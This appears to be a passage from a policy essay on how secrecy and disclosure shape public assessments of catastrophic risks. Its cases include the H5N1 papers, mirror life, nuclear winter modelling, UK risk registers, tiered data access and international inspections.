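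Detlefsen represented an industry that wanted people to keep buying milk, and readers could not check the studies he described. Later public experiments gave him some support. In *The Case of Botulinum Toxin in Milk*, Weingart, Schreiber and colleagues (2010) found that ordinary pasteurisation destroyed far more of the toxin than people had expected, making the scenario less threatening. Another study that year was less reassuring, so the question was not fully settled. Weingart and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no earlier measurements in milk. If Detlefsen's account is right, they spent time and money on a question that government scientists had first studied half a century earlier.

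Secrecy had therefore probably made the public estimate worse, and it also affected the argument about defences. Wein told Check that neither industry nor government had noticeably shifted its attention from ordinary food safety to security. Detlefsen replied that the FDA had raised the milk scenario with the industry in 2002 and that companies had quietly tightened their precautions since. Both men may have accurately reported what they could see. Even the companies lacked some of the evidence, because the FDA had classified its first detailed assessments of weak points in the food supply. To compensate, the FDA taught companies to do their own assessments.

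Detlefsen recommended a formal system for vetting such papers, which the lawyer Brian Gorman had proposed. Scientists and security officials would review a sensitive paper together and could agree to delay its publication. If they disagreed, the government could classify the paper, but only after giving the scientists a hearing. Under this system, the two sides would have had a set procedure to follow in 2005 instead of having to improvise. The government would also have had the power to block the paper, which it lacked at the time. If it had used that power, the people who found the paper's errors might not have been able to read it.

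A panel can avoid some of these problems by asking regulators and companies, before it publishes, whether they hold unpublished measurements that contradict its main assumptions, even if they will only say yes or no. Wein and Liu could also have written a shorter paper that gave the range of possible casualties and compared the defences without setting out the full model. That would probably have been enough for officials, though not for the scientists who wanted to test the calculations.

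### The bird flu papers

Six years later, a similar dispute arose over experimental results. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his team had made H5N1 avian influenza spread through the air between laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result by a different method. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but those who catch it from birds often become severely ill. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 860 confirmed human cases from 2003 to early 2018, 454 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because doctors are less likely to test people with mild infections.

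Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, to review both. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board advised the government to request versions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The government passed on this advice in December 2011 but could not compel the journals to follow it. The Dutch government, however, claimed that Fouchier legally needed an export licence before he could send his full paper abroad.

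Critics thought the research had created a danger instead of studying one, and that publishing the details would make it much easier for someone to produce a harmful strain. Supporters said health officials needed to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. Natural strains already carried these changes, though none had all of them. This made the information more useful for surveillance, but only in countries that could test bird samples quickly enough to act on the results, and many could not.

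The board's chair explained that it did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them, so the plan depended on a way to share the full papers with only those people. Somebody would have had to decide which researchers and health officials in dozens of countries qualified, and make sure that they passed nothing on. US officials found that export controls and freedom-of-information law complicated this. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 people, mostly influenza experts, who concluded that nobody could set up a workable system soon. They favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

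In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers eased some members' fears, partly by making clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to animals that caught it through the air than early reports had suggested. Michael Osterholm, a member who remained opposed, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. Fouchier obtained his export licence, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

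The reversal does not show that the first recommendation was wrong. Most members had wanted a middle course, and when that proved impossible they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful. The result might have been different if a system for sharing the details had existed before the papers were written. The Paraphrase Project, a study of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders, has since shown that such a system can work on a small scale. Only vetted researchers can obtain its most hazardous data.

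The dispute also gave the experiments far more publicity than two virology papers would normally receive. Fouchier added to the publicity by calling the virus he created "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Afterwards, the US government began reviewing some proposed experiments before funding them.

### The warning about mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror life tried to act even earlier. Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create one, and supported the warning with a technical report of about 300 pages.

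They feared that immune systems, which recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, would often fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and other organisms that keep natural bacteria in check could not attack it either. The bacterium might then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They wanted researchers to stop trying to make mirror bacteria, and funders to refuse to support such work, unless strong new evidence showed that the organisms would be safe.

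No government or journal tried to block the warning about mirror bacteria, so the scientists who wrote it had to judge the hazard themselves. They went public mainly because a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. This left time to debate the danger, and no one could use the report to make the organism soon. The idea was also already public, and respectable laboratories were pursuing it for its scientific interest. Some of the scientists behind the warning, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell before they understood the danger. If the group had kept its concerns secret, other well-meaning scientists would have continued this work.

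Some biologists thought the warning premature. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, cautioned against letting fears about an organism that is still far off hold back research on mirror molecules. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they might make long-lasting drugs. The scientists who issued the warning also wanted such work to continue, so the disagreement is largely over where to draw the line between useful chemistry and steps towards a living mirror cell.

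A long report on how an organism could devastate the biosphere is an obvious attention hazard, because it might interest a group that wants to cause a catastrophe and is prepared to wait. The report could not rule this out, and the risk will grow as the technology improves, because the report cannot be withdrawn when the organism becomes easier to make. But a secret warning could hardly have persuaded research funders around the world to change their policies.

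Since the warning, scientists have discussed mirror life at several meetings, including conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. Progress towards binding rules has been slower. When the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reset its Doomsday Clock in January 2026, it listed mirror life among the threats and noted that the international community still had no plan to deal with it.

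Publishing a warning suits dangers that careful people might create by mistake, because many of them will heed it. It is less suited to a weakness that an attacker could exploit today. The milk-supply paper described a system that already existed, so there might not have been ten years to fix the problem.

### Why later events settle so little

Nobody is known to have used the milk-supply paper or the influenza papers in an attack. This is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because such attacks are rare even without publication. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a particular kind of attack was 1 in 1,000 before a paper was published, and that the paper either doubled it or made no difference. The chance of 20 years without an attack is 96.1% if the paper doubled the risk and 98.0% if it made no difference. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities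 equally likely would, after 20 years without an attack, still put the probability that the paper had doubled the risk at 49.5%.

Outsiders might not hear about a near miss. A group could read a paper, try to use it and fail without anyone noticing. If an intelligence agency found the paper on a terrorist's computer, it might well classify the discovery.

Since Morland's hydrogen bomb article was published, India and North Korea have announced thermonuclear tests, in 1998 and 2017 respectively, though many analysts doubt that India's worked as intended. No public evidence connects either programme to the article. Both countries had experienced weapons scientists and other sources, but neither has published a history of its designs that would show what those scientists had read.

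The benefits of publication are almost as hard to trace. Morland believed his article strengthened the protests that helped close the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver, but the plant also had a long record of fires and contamination. In July 2005, a month after the milk-supply paper appeared, federal agencies launched a joint programme to help states and food companies look for weak points, though they must have started planning it earlier. The Department of Homeland Security was also funding work on a faster test for botulinum toxin in food, much as Alberts had hoped, but the FDA had been worried about milk since at least 2002.

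When H5N1 spread among US dairy cattle in 2024, scientists checked the virus for genetic changes that might help it infect mammals. They drew on many earlier studies, so it is difficult to tell how much the two disputed papers added. Similarly, if nobody has built a mirror bacterium by 2040, it may be unclear whether the warning worked or the task was too hard.

Before publishing a sensitive detail, panels could write down who they expect will be able to use it and for what. They could collect better evidence about the benefits by asking those people a few years later whether they had used it that way.

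## Assessing from open sources and ranges of assumptions

A panel can avoid many disputes over publication by not using sensitive facts. It can work from public evidence and, where a value is secret or unknown, try a range of values, which analysts call parametric analysis.

Analysts first estimate hidden quantities from public evidence, as Kristensen and Korda do for arsenals. They then build scenarios, such as a war between two particular countries, to supply the inputs for a model. Finally, they vary those inputs and report which conclusions hold across the whole range and which depend on a value they cannot determine. If a model predicted famine whether 100 or 400 warheads hit cities, readers would not need to see the target list to assess that conclusion.

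The same steps work for an engineered pandemic. An analyst can vary how easily a disease spreads, how often it kills and how long a vaccine takes to arrive, without describing any particular pathogen. The results might show, for example, how much an earlier vaccine would reduce deaths across a wide range of diseases.

### Nuclear winter in the 1980s

Scientists used this approach in the 1980s to study nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities rose high enough to block sunlight for months. They had no access to American or Soviet war plans, so they modelled wars of very different sizes.

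The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a body of the International Council of Scientific Unions, organised the largest of these studies. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, contributed to its two volumes, published in 1985 and 1986. While physicists still disagreed about how far temperatures would fall, the biologists and agricultural scientists who worked on one volume calculated how much cold, darkness and drought the main crops could stand. They found that a drop of a few degrees during the growing season could ruin harvests in some important farming regions. They concluded that after a large war more people might starve than die from the explosions, many of them in countries that no weapon had struck.

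In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a more detailed model, which predicted much milder cooling than the first studies had. The warning about food still held because it did not depend on the coldest forecasts.

### The two phases of the 2025 study

Arsenals, cities and climate models have changed since then, and Congress called for a new review in its defence law for fiscal year 2021. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, commissioned the review from the National Academies, which published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

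The plan had two parallel phases. In the first, committee members with security clearances would use classified information to evaluate how modellers estimate the source term, which here means mainly smoke and other particles. They would write a classified interim report and an unclassified summary. In the fully unclassified second phase, the committee would choose representative scenarios and review the models of fire, smoke, climate and harm to society, using the summary as needed.

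The summary was to present its results parametrically and leave out any specific scenario. This is a sensible way to publish something from secret work. Readers might learn how the smoke increases as the number of burning cities rises from 50 to 500, but not which number military planners expect. The protection depends on how the analysts choose the range. If they always ran their model from half the secret value to double it, anyone who knew this could recover the value by doubling the lower limit. Limits taken from public estimates would reveal less.

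It is unclear whether the committee ever released this summary. The 2025 report covers only the second phase, and the statement of task in its introduction still describes the summary in the future tense. Classified briefings had not changed the conclusions of the earlier committee on nuclear risk methods, but outsiders would need the summary to judge whether the classified work made a difference here.

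### Four scenarios without probabilities

The open phase produced four scenarios. Three are wars, between the United States and Russia (2,000 warheads used), the United States and China (400), and India and Pakistan (150). In the fourth, a country detonates a single warhead away from any city to show its resolve.

The committee based the three larger scenarios on public estimates of arsenals and assumed, as earlier studies had, that countries would use about half of the weapons available to them. This fraction allows for weapons in reserve or under repair, and for a war that escalates in stages and may stop early. In effect, it substitutes for several secret war plans. A 1985 National Research Council study estimated that the fraction was accurate to within a factor of two for a general nuclear war.

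The committee used a public handbook from 1977 to estimate the effects of each explosion. Much of the handbook is based on measurements from tests in the 1950s, and its simple models ignore complications such as tall buildings that shade others from the heat. The Defense and Energy departments hold more detailed data, and the National Academies note that there are established channels for releasing it.

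The committee did not give the scenarios probabilities or estimate the smoke, cooling or hunger that each war would cause, and its report mostly leaves out radioactive fallout. The scenarios are meant as common starting points for other researchers. This is useful because past studies assumed such different wars that their results are hard to compare. If two teams start with the same 150 warheads and the same targets but predict different temperatures, the difference must come from the rest of their modelling.

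### How far the estimates can spread

Cities contain more material to burn than most military sites, so the number of detonations in or near urban areas matters more to the climate than the total. The committee warned that the number of warheads in each war could be less than half or more than double its figure. The table shows the results of halving and doubling the number of urban detonations in the three larger scenarios.

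| Scenario | Total warheads | Urban detonations | Half | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 90 | 360 |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

The war between India and Pakistan burns the fewest urban areas across the ranges, since even its doubled figure of 40 is below the lowest figure for the other two wars. The order of the other two can change, because a war between the United States and China could involve as many as 360 urban detonations and a war between the United States and Russia as few as 200.

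The two larger wars differ much less in urban explosive power than in total warheads. The US–Russia scenario has five times as many warheads as the US–China one but only 2.2 times as many urban detonations, because the committee placed 20% of the US–Russia warheads in or near urban areas and 45% of the US–China warheads. The urban warheads in the US–China scenario are also more powerful on average, so the committee's figures add up to about 88 megatons in urban areas for the US–Russia war and 84 megatons for the US–China war. If the area burned depended only on explosive power, the two wars would produce nearly the same amount of urban smoke.

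Getting from detonations to a change in climate requires more values that nobody knows well. Smoke can cool the Earth for years only if it reaches the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. A simple version of the calculation is:

smoke in the stratosphere = urban detonations × smoke per detonation × share that reaches the stratosphere

The smoke per detonation depends on how much fuel a city contains and how much of it burns. The share that reaches the stratosphere depends on the heat of the fires and on the weather. In the next table, the number of detonations comes from the India–Pakistan scenario, and the other two values are invented.

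| | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban detonations | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Smoke per detonation (tonnes) | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4 |
| Share that reaches the stratosphere | 15% | 75% | 5 |
| Smoke in the stratosphere (tonnes) | 37,500 | 3,000,000 | 80 |

If assessors knew the exact number of urban detonations, the highest estimate would still be 20 times the lowest, but if they knew the other two values instead, it would be only four times the lowest. The amount of wood, plastic and fuel in the cities of India and Pakistan is uncertain because it is hard to measure, not because any government has classified it. The behaviour of a fire on that scale is also hard to measure.

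Scientists who assume the same war can therefore disagree about its effects. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated an exchange of 100 small nuclear weapons between India and Pakistan, and found that little of the soot would reach the stratosphere. Alan Robock, Owen Brian Toon and others had predicted years of cooling from the same number of weapons. They objected that Reisner's team had modelled its fires on a part of Atlanta with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. The National Academies committee later heard presentations from Reisner, Robock and Toon, and still listed the amount of smoke reaching the stratosphere among the uncertainties.

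The 80-fold range is a little misleading, because its ends are reached only when all three values are at their extremes together. If the values vary independently, the chance that all three fall in the top fifth of their possible outcomes is only 1 in 125. But an analyst who narrows the range for this reason has to say how likely each value is, and parametric analysis cannot supply those probabilities.

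Halving and doubling may also give too narrow a range for what is secret, because it keeps the share of warheads that hit urban areas fixed at 13% in the India–Pakistan war. In a 2019 study, Toon and his colleagues assumed that the two countries would use 250 weapons against urban targets, more than six times the doubled figure of 40. The two studies differ mostly in their assumptions about what each side would attack, which is one of the most closely guarded parts of a war plan. If the number of urban detonations could range from 10 to 250, that row of the table would span a factor of 25, slightly more than the other two values combined.

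In this example, secrecy about targets matters about as much as ignorance about fuel and smoke. Even someone with a stolen war plan could not be sure of the number, because leaders could depart from the plan or stop fighting before completing it.

### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

An international panel now has to deal with the same unknowns. In late 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, after a proposal led by Ireland and New Zealand. In the Assembly's disarmament committee that November, 144 countries, including China, voted for the proposal, and 30, including the United States, abstained. Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it.

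Much is still unsettled about how a nuclear war would affect countries far from the fighting, as the dispute between Reisner and Robock shows. Those countries have an obvious interest in the answer but no say in the war plans. Britain argued that the world did not need a panel to know that nuclear war would be devastating, which is fair about the explosions but not about these distant effects.

The panel has 21 members. In *Ending Nuclear Weapons Before They End Us*, Abbasi (2025) describes its mandate as examining the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scales, including those for the climate, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. The mandate also covers radiation, which the National Academies committee mostly set aside.

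The resolution tells the panel to seek evidence widely, including from international organisations, the Red Cross and affected communities, and calls on UN agencies to contribute data and studies. It does not give the panel a right to see any state's secrets, so the panel has to rely on published research and whatever governments volunteer. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed the members in July 2025. As of late 2026, they are still preparing their final report, which is due in 2027.

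The panel's mandate covers the effects of nuclear war, so it can avoid estimating how likely a war is, a subject on which even more information is secret. It does not need to know what a president would do after a false alarm, or what intelligence agencies think of an adversary's intentions. But without an estimate of likelihood, its report will not show whether the danger is growing, or how nuclear war compares with threats that are less destructive but more likely.

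The panel cannot avoid secrecy completely, because it has to assume a set of targets before it can calculate any effects. It could publish results for several sets, including one with mostly military targets and one with mostly cities. Governments that objected to the choice of targets could then see how much difference it made, and would have to explain which assumption they thought was wrong.

### Adding probabilities by expert judgement

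Ranking nuclear war against other dangers requires an estimate of its probability. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, published a ranking of 17 threats in October 2026. They include nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, as well as familiar causes of ill health such as smoking.

The commission compared the threats using disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commission scored each threat by the difference between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100, which is the loss that policy could prevent. For nuclear war and malicious AI, the score also accounts for how likely the event is.

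Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives these scores for some of the threats:

| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100 (billions of DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

For comparison, COVID-19 caused about half a billion DALYs. One person can suffer from several of these threats, so the scores overlap, and Dockrill (2026) warns in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* against adding them together.

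The commission also estimated that preventing nuclear war could avert about 133 million deaths. This is an average over possible futures, most of which contain no nuclear war. Removing a 2.7% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people would give that figure, as would removing a 13.3% chance of a war that kills 1 billion. A government might prepare quite differently for these two cases, so it is more useful to publish the probability and the death toll separately.

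The commission used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking people for numerical judgements, to estimate the chance that either threat wipes out humanity. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission's odds came from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 89 "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events, and 80 subject experts about catastrophes before 2100. Participants made their own estimates, argued about them in teams, and then revised them.

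The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.4%, and the AI specialists at 3%. For extinction from nuclear war, the institute's own report gave typical estimates of about 0.07% from superforecasters and 0.55% from nuclear specialists. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The AI question was also broader than the threat the commission considered, because it covered extinction caused by AI in any way, even without a malicious user.

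If each threat's score rises in proportion to its probability, nuclear war would overtake obesity if it were 2.5 times as likely, and malicious AI would do so if it were 2.2 times as likely. Superforecasters and specialists differ by a factor of more than seven on the probability of each threat, so the order of the ranking is uncertain. But even if both scores were divided by 7.5, nuclear war would still score about 1.2 billion DALYs and malicious AI about 1.4 billion. Both exceed the commission's threshold of one billion for a major catastrophic threat, so they would probably stay on the list whichever group was right.

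The commission considered more than scores when it ranked the threats. It put nuclear war and malicious AI at the top of a "threat pyramid", above the other 15, because they could cause extinction. That seems wise, since the obesity score is extrapolated from a loss that doctors can already count, while the scores for nuclear war and malicious AI depend on events that have never happened.

Dockrill reports that the commission left mirror life out of its ranking because it was too early to quantify the danger. The list includes natural pandemics, but an engineered pandemic appears only as something that malicious AI might help to cause. A ranking that needs numbers will tend to omit the threats for which evidence is scarcest, whether because nobody has done the research or because a state has classified it.

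Expert elicitation can turn scattered knowledge into a number and show how much informed people disagree, but averaging experts' answers cannot replace evidence they have never seen. Most people in the tournament presumably had no access to intelligence on weapons programmes. An expert who did know secrets might give a better answer but could not fully explain it. Anderson notes that the commission's report does not name the forecasters, which makes it even harder for readers to ask them for their reasons.

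Forecasts also go out of date. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Anderson contrasts the specialists' 3% for the whole century with the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A new tournament might well produce higher numbers, although Hubinger's estimate is only one researcher's opinion.

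A good forecasting record also doesn't settle whom to believe about rare disasters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known fairly soon, and nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to use it. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions and found that participants' accuracy had little to do with how high they rated the long-term risks. The check therefore gave no clear reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% to the specialists' 3%.

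## Letting vetted experts examine restricted evidence

Restricted evidence can still inform a public assessment if a few approved people examine it and tell everyone else what they concluded. The table compares four such arrangements, including a last one in which even the inspectors do not see the secret.

| Arrangement | Who sees the restricted evidence | What others receive | Who can check that the two agree |
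|---|---|---|---|
| Paired risk reports in Britain | Officials and the experts they invite | A public register that scores most of the risks | The invited experts and, occasionally, a public inquiry |
| Tiered access to research data | Researchers whom a committee approves | A journal article without the most hazardous data | The approved researchers |
| Nuclear and chemical inspections | International inspectors | Detailed reports for governments, short conclusions for the public | Member governments, in part |
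| Zero-knowledge warhead tests | Only the country that owns the warhead | A match or a mismatch, shown to the inspectors | The inspectors, by repeating the test |

### Britain's secret assessment and public register

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the worst emergencies the country could face. It publishes what it calls the "external version" as the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Officials write a plausible worst case for each risk and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They estimate the chance of an attack within two years by weighing the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

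Readers of the public UK risk register see the final score but not the judgements behind it. They cannot tell whether an attack scores low because nobody wants to attempt it or because the defences are good. In *UK risk register digest*, Hall (2023) could only suppose that the classified version contains a profile of the country's vulnerabilities.

The most sensitive risks are even harder to interpret. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) combines them into groups and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. Suppose a group contains one attack with a 20% chance (a score of 4) and another with a 0.5% chance (a score of 2). Their average score is 3, which represents a 1% to 5% chance, although the chance of at least one of the attacks is about 20%. In the 2025 edition, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3. Readers could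 not tell whether every such attack had become slightly less likely or one had become much less likely.

The UK National Risk Register groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks together and sorts them only by scale, so it gives no separate figure for a biological attack. In 2025 the larger attacks were in the same likelihood category as a national power failure. The matrix in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts them in a lower category, with civil nuclear accidents. Nuclear miscalculation between other countries also dropped a category. The guide's only explanation is that further evidence had strengthened a number of the assessments of state and terrorist threats.

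According to the guide, the government does not publish or individually list "some highly sensitive areas". The 2025 register had an entry for nuclear miscalculation not involving Britain or its allies, but none for a nuclear attack on Britain. It described a conventional attack on Britain but did not place it on the matrix.

Outside experts examine the classified version. In 2021 the Cabinet Office, the department that runs the assessment, commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. The academy's public advice was general, for example to consider several scenarios for each risk and pay less attention to likelihood. Some of its effects were still visible in the next public register. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* reports that the register included variations on the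 worst cases and separated sudden emergencies from long-term problems, as the academy had recommended.

The experts' independence depends partly on who chooses them. Under internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the department responsible for a risk "may" consult outside academics, among others. Separate expert groups reviewed only the risks that cut across the most departments, so a department could often have avoided a critic by consulting someone else.

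COVID-19 exposed a mistake that these checks had missed. For years the government had planned for a pandemic of a disease like influenza. In 2024 the inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and partly blamed groupthink among officials and their advisers. But secrecy cannot explain the whole failure, because the public register contained the same assumption. Any reader could have challenged it, but publishing a conclusion does little good if nobody outside government has the time or a reason to test it.

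The inquiry was a much stronger check than the invited experts because it could legally compel the government to hand over documents. It also published some of them, though only after Covid-19 had killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. They included an extract from a restricted version of the assessment (UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023)), so outsiders could compare parts of the internal and public versions.

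The inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to scrutinise the country's preparations. In its reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny to reduce groupthink. By July 2025 it had set up five groups of outside experts to review the classified risks regularly, and it planned three more. It also published an analysis of long-term risks for the first time. Six months earlier, the register had described the government's internal analysis of these risks as classified, so at least some of that secrecy was evidently unnecessary.

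### An American assessment with no secret half

The United States came close to requiring a similar pair of reports. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes a bill that would have required the president to send Congress an unclassified assessment of global catastrophic risk, with an optional classified version. The director of national intelligence would have sat on the committee that prepared it.

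Neither provision is in the law that Congress passed that December. As codified in the U.S. Code, the Act makes the secretary of homeland security responsible for the assessment and does not mention a classified version, so it neither requires nor forbids one. The director of national intelligence is not among the officials whom the secretary must involve, though the secretary can add others. The "annex" that the Act requires is a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe, which officials must add to federal emergency plans.

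The department asked RAND to do the analysis. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, used only "unclassified, nonsensitive literature" and published the result in full. They listed the databases they searched and their search terms, so anyone can repeat the search and look for work they missed. Because the published assessment did not rely on secret evidence, no official had to vouch that such evidence supported its conclusions. The National Academies, by contrast, drew on classified briefings for their 2024 study of how to analyse nuclear risks.

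The disadvantage is that the assessment could not reduce uncertainty about questions on which the best evidence may be secret. Willis and colleagues reported that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common but little evidence about the risk from engineered ones. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence on engineered pandemics is secret and how much does not exist.

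The Act could help with this, because it requires the secretary to explain what limits the assessment and how the government might overcome those limits. An official with access to the intelligence could use that explanation to state whether the intelligence would change any of the public conclusions, without revealing what it contains. But the Act requires a new report only every ten years, so an omission could go uncorrected for that long.

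### Tiered access to hazardous data

Tiered access means releasing information in levels, with stricter vetting for the more hazardous levels. The people who argued over the H5N1 papers wanted such a system but could not create one in time. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) was published in *Science* in October 2025 with such a system already in place. The paper showed that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that the order-screening software used by DNA suppliers often missed them, and that updated software caught many more.

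The research was part of Microsoft's Paraphrase Project. The company's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team worked confidentially for ten months with DNA suppliers and other partners on tests and fixes, and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use. Software engineers handle newly discovered security flaws in the same way. The team then asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts how much to publish. Some wanted everything released so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted less released because of the danger.

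The compromise was to publish the paper and entrust the more hazardous data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share it.

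Separate access tiers help because the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose each user independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the material in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then 22% with 50 users and 2.5% with 5. A system with a single level would have to either give all 50 users the most dangerous files or deny most of them the less dangerous ones.

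IBBIS can lift the restrictions when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. The project gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the files and vetting users in perpetuity. This is sensible because the data may still be hazardous after the grant that produced it ends, and a vetting service that ran out of money would have to deny everyone access or stop vetting users.

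The weakest point is the gatekeeper's independence. IBBIS helps decide who may check the paper's work, and it employs one of the paper's authors, Tessa Alexanian. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* shows that several other authors work for DNA suppliers or companies involved in screening. The project needed their expertise, and nothing suggests that IBBIS has turned away critics. But Microsoft does not name the committee's members or give any figures for requests, approvals and refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many researchers the committee has approved.

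The non-disclosure agreements might also prevent users from publishing evidence of a serious mistake. A user who found one could presumably announce that the result was wrong, but other scientists would then have to decide which of two groups who had seen the files to believe.

Tiered access suits this paper because readers can understand the argument without the withheld files. It would be harder to apply to a risk assessment whose most hazardous content is its ranking of dangers, because the ranking is also the main conclusion. Tiered access may suit software better. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes controlling access to AI tools for biology.

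### How international inspectors protect secrets

International inspectors face a harder version of this problem because they must persuade governments that distrust one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Few governments would admit the agency's inspectors if the inspectors' notes might reach a rival. The agency's standard agreement therefore obliges it to protect commercial and other secrets. A country can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, and it can reject individual inspectors.

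The agency gives its governing board, which represents 35 countries, a detailed annual report and publishes a short statement of its conclusions. For some countries that have accepted wider inspections, it concludes that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For countries that have accepted only the standard inspections, it can draw that conclusion only about the material they declared.

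Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly accounted for the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. At the same time, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly at the same nuclear complex the inspectors were visiting. Their conclusion about the declared material could be correct and still badly mislead outsiders about the danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency introduced wider inspections in 1997 largely because of this failure.

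The IAEA also receives intelligence documents from governments, which may forbid it to share them. In 2008 the agency was questioning Iran about papers that appeared to describe past work on weapons. It had received many of them only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran called the papers forgeries. The agency had good reason to protect its sources, but the restriction made it harder for Iran to answer the allegations and also helped it dismiss them.

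The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. A company or government hosting OPCW inspectors may cover equipment and put away unrelated papers. The inspectors can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, to avoid revealing a factory's other products.

The OPCW sometimes pairs a public summary with a confidential report for member governments. In 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories tested samples, and its public summary confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The chemical's name and structure appeared only in the confidential report. Russia, which Britain accused of the attack, is a member, so Britain let its main opponent examine the findings. This made a false summary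 much riskier to publish. The OPCW did not say who had carried out the attack, because Britain had asked it only to identify the chemical.

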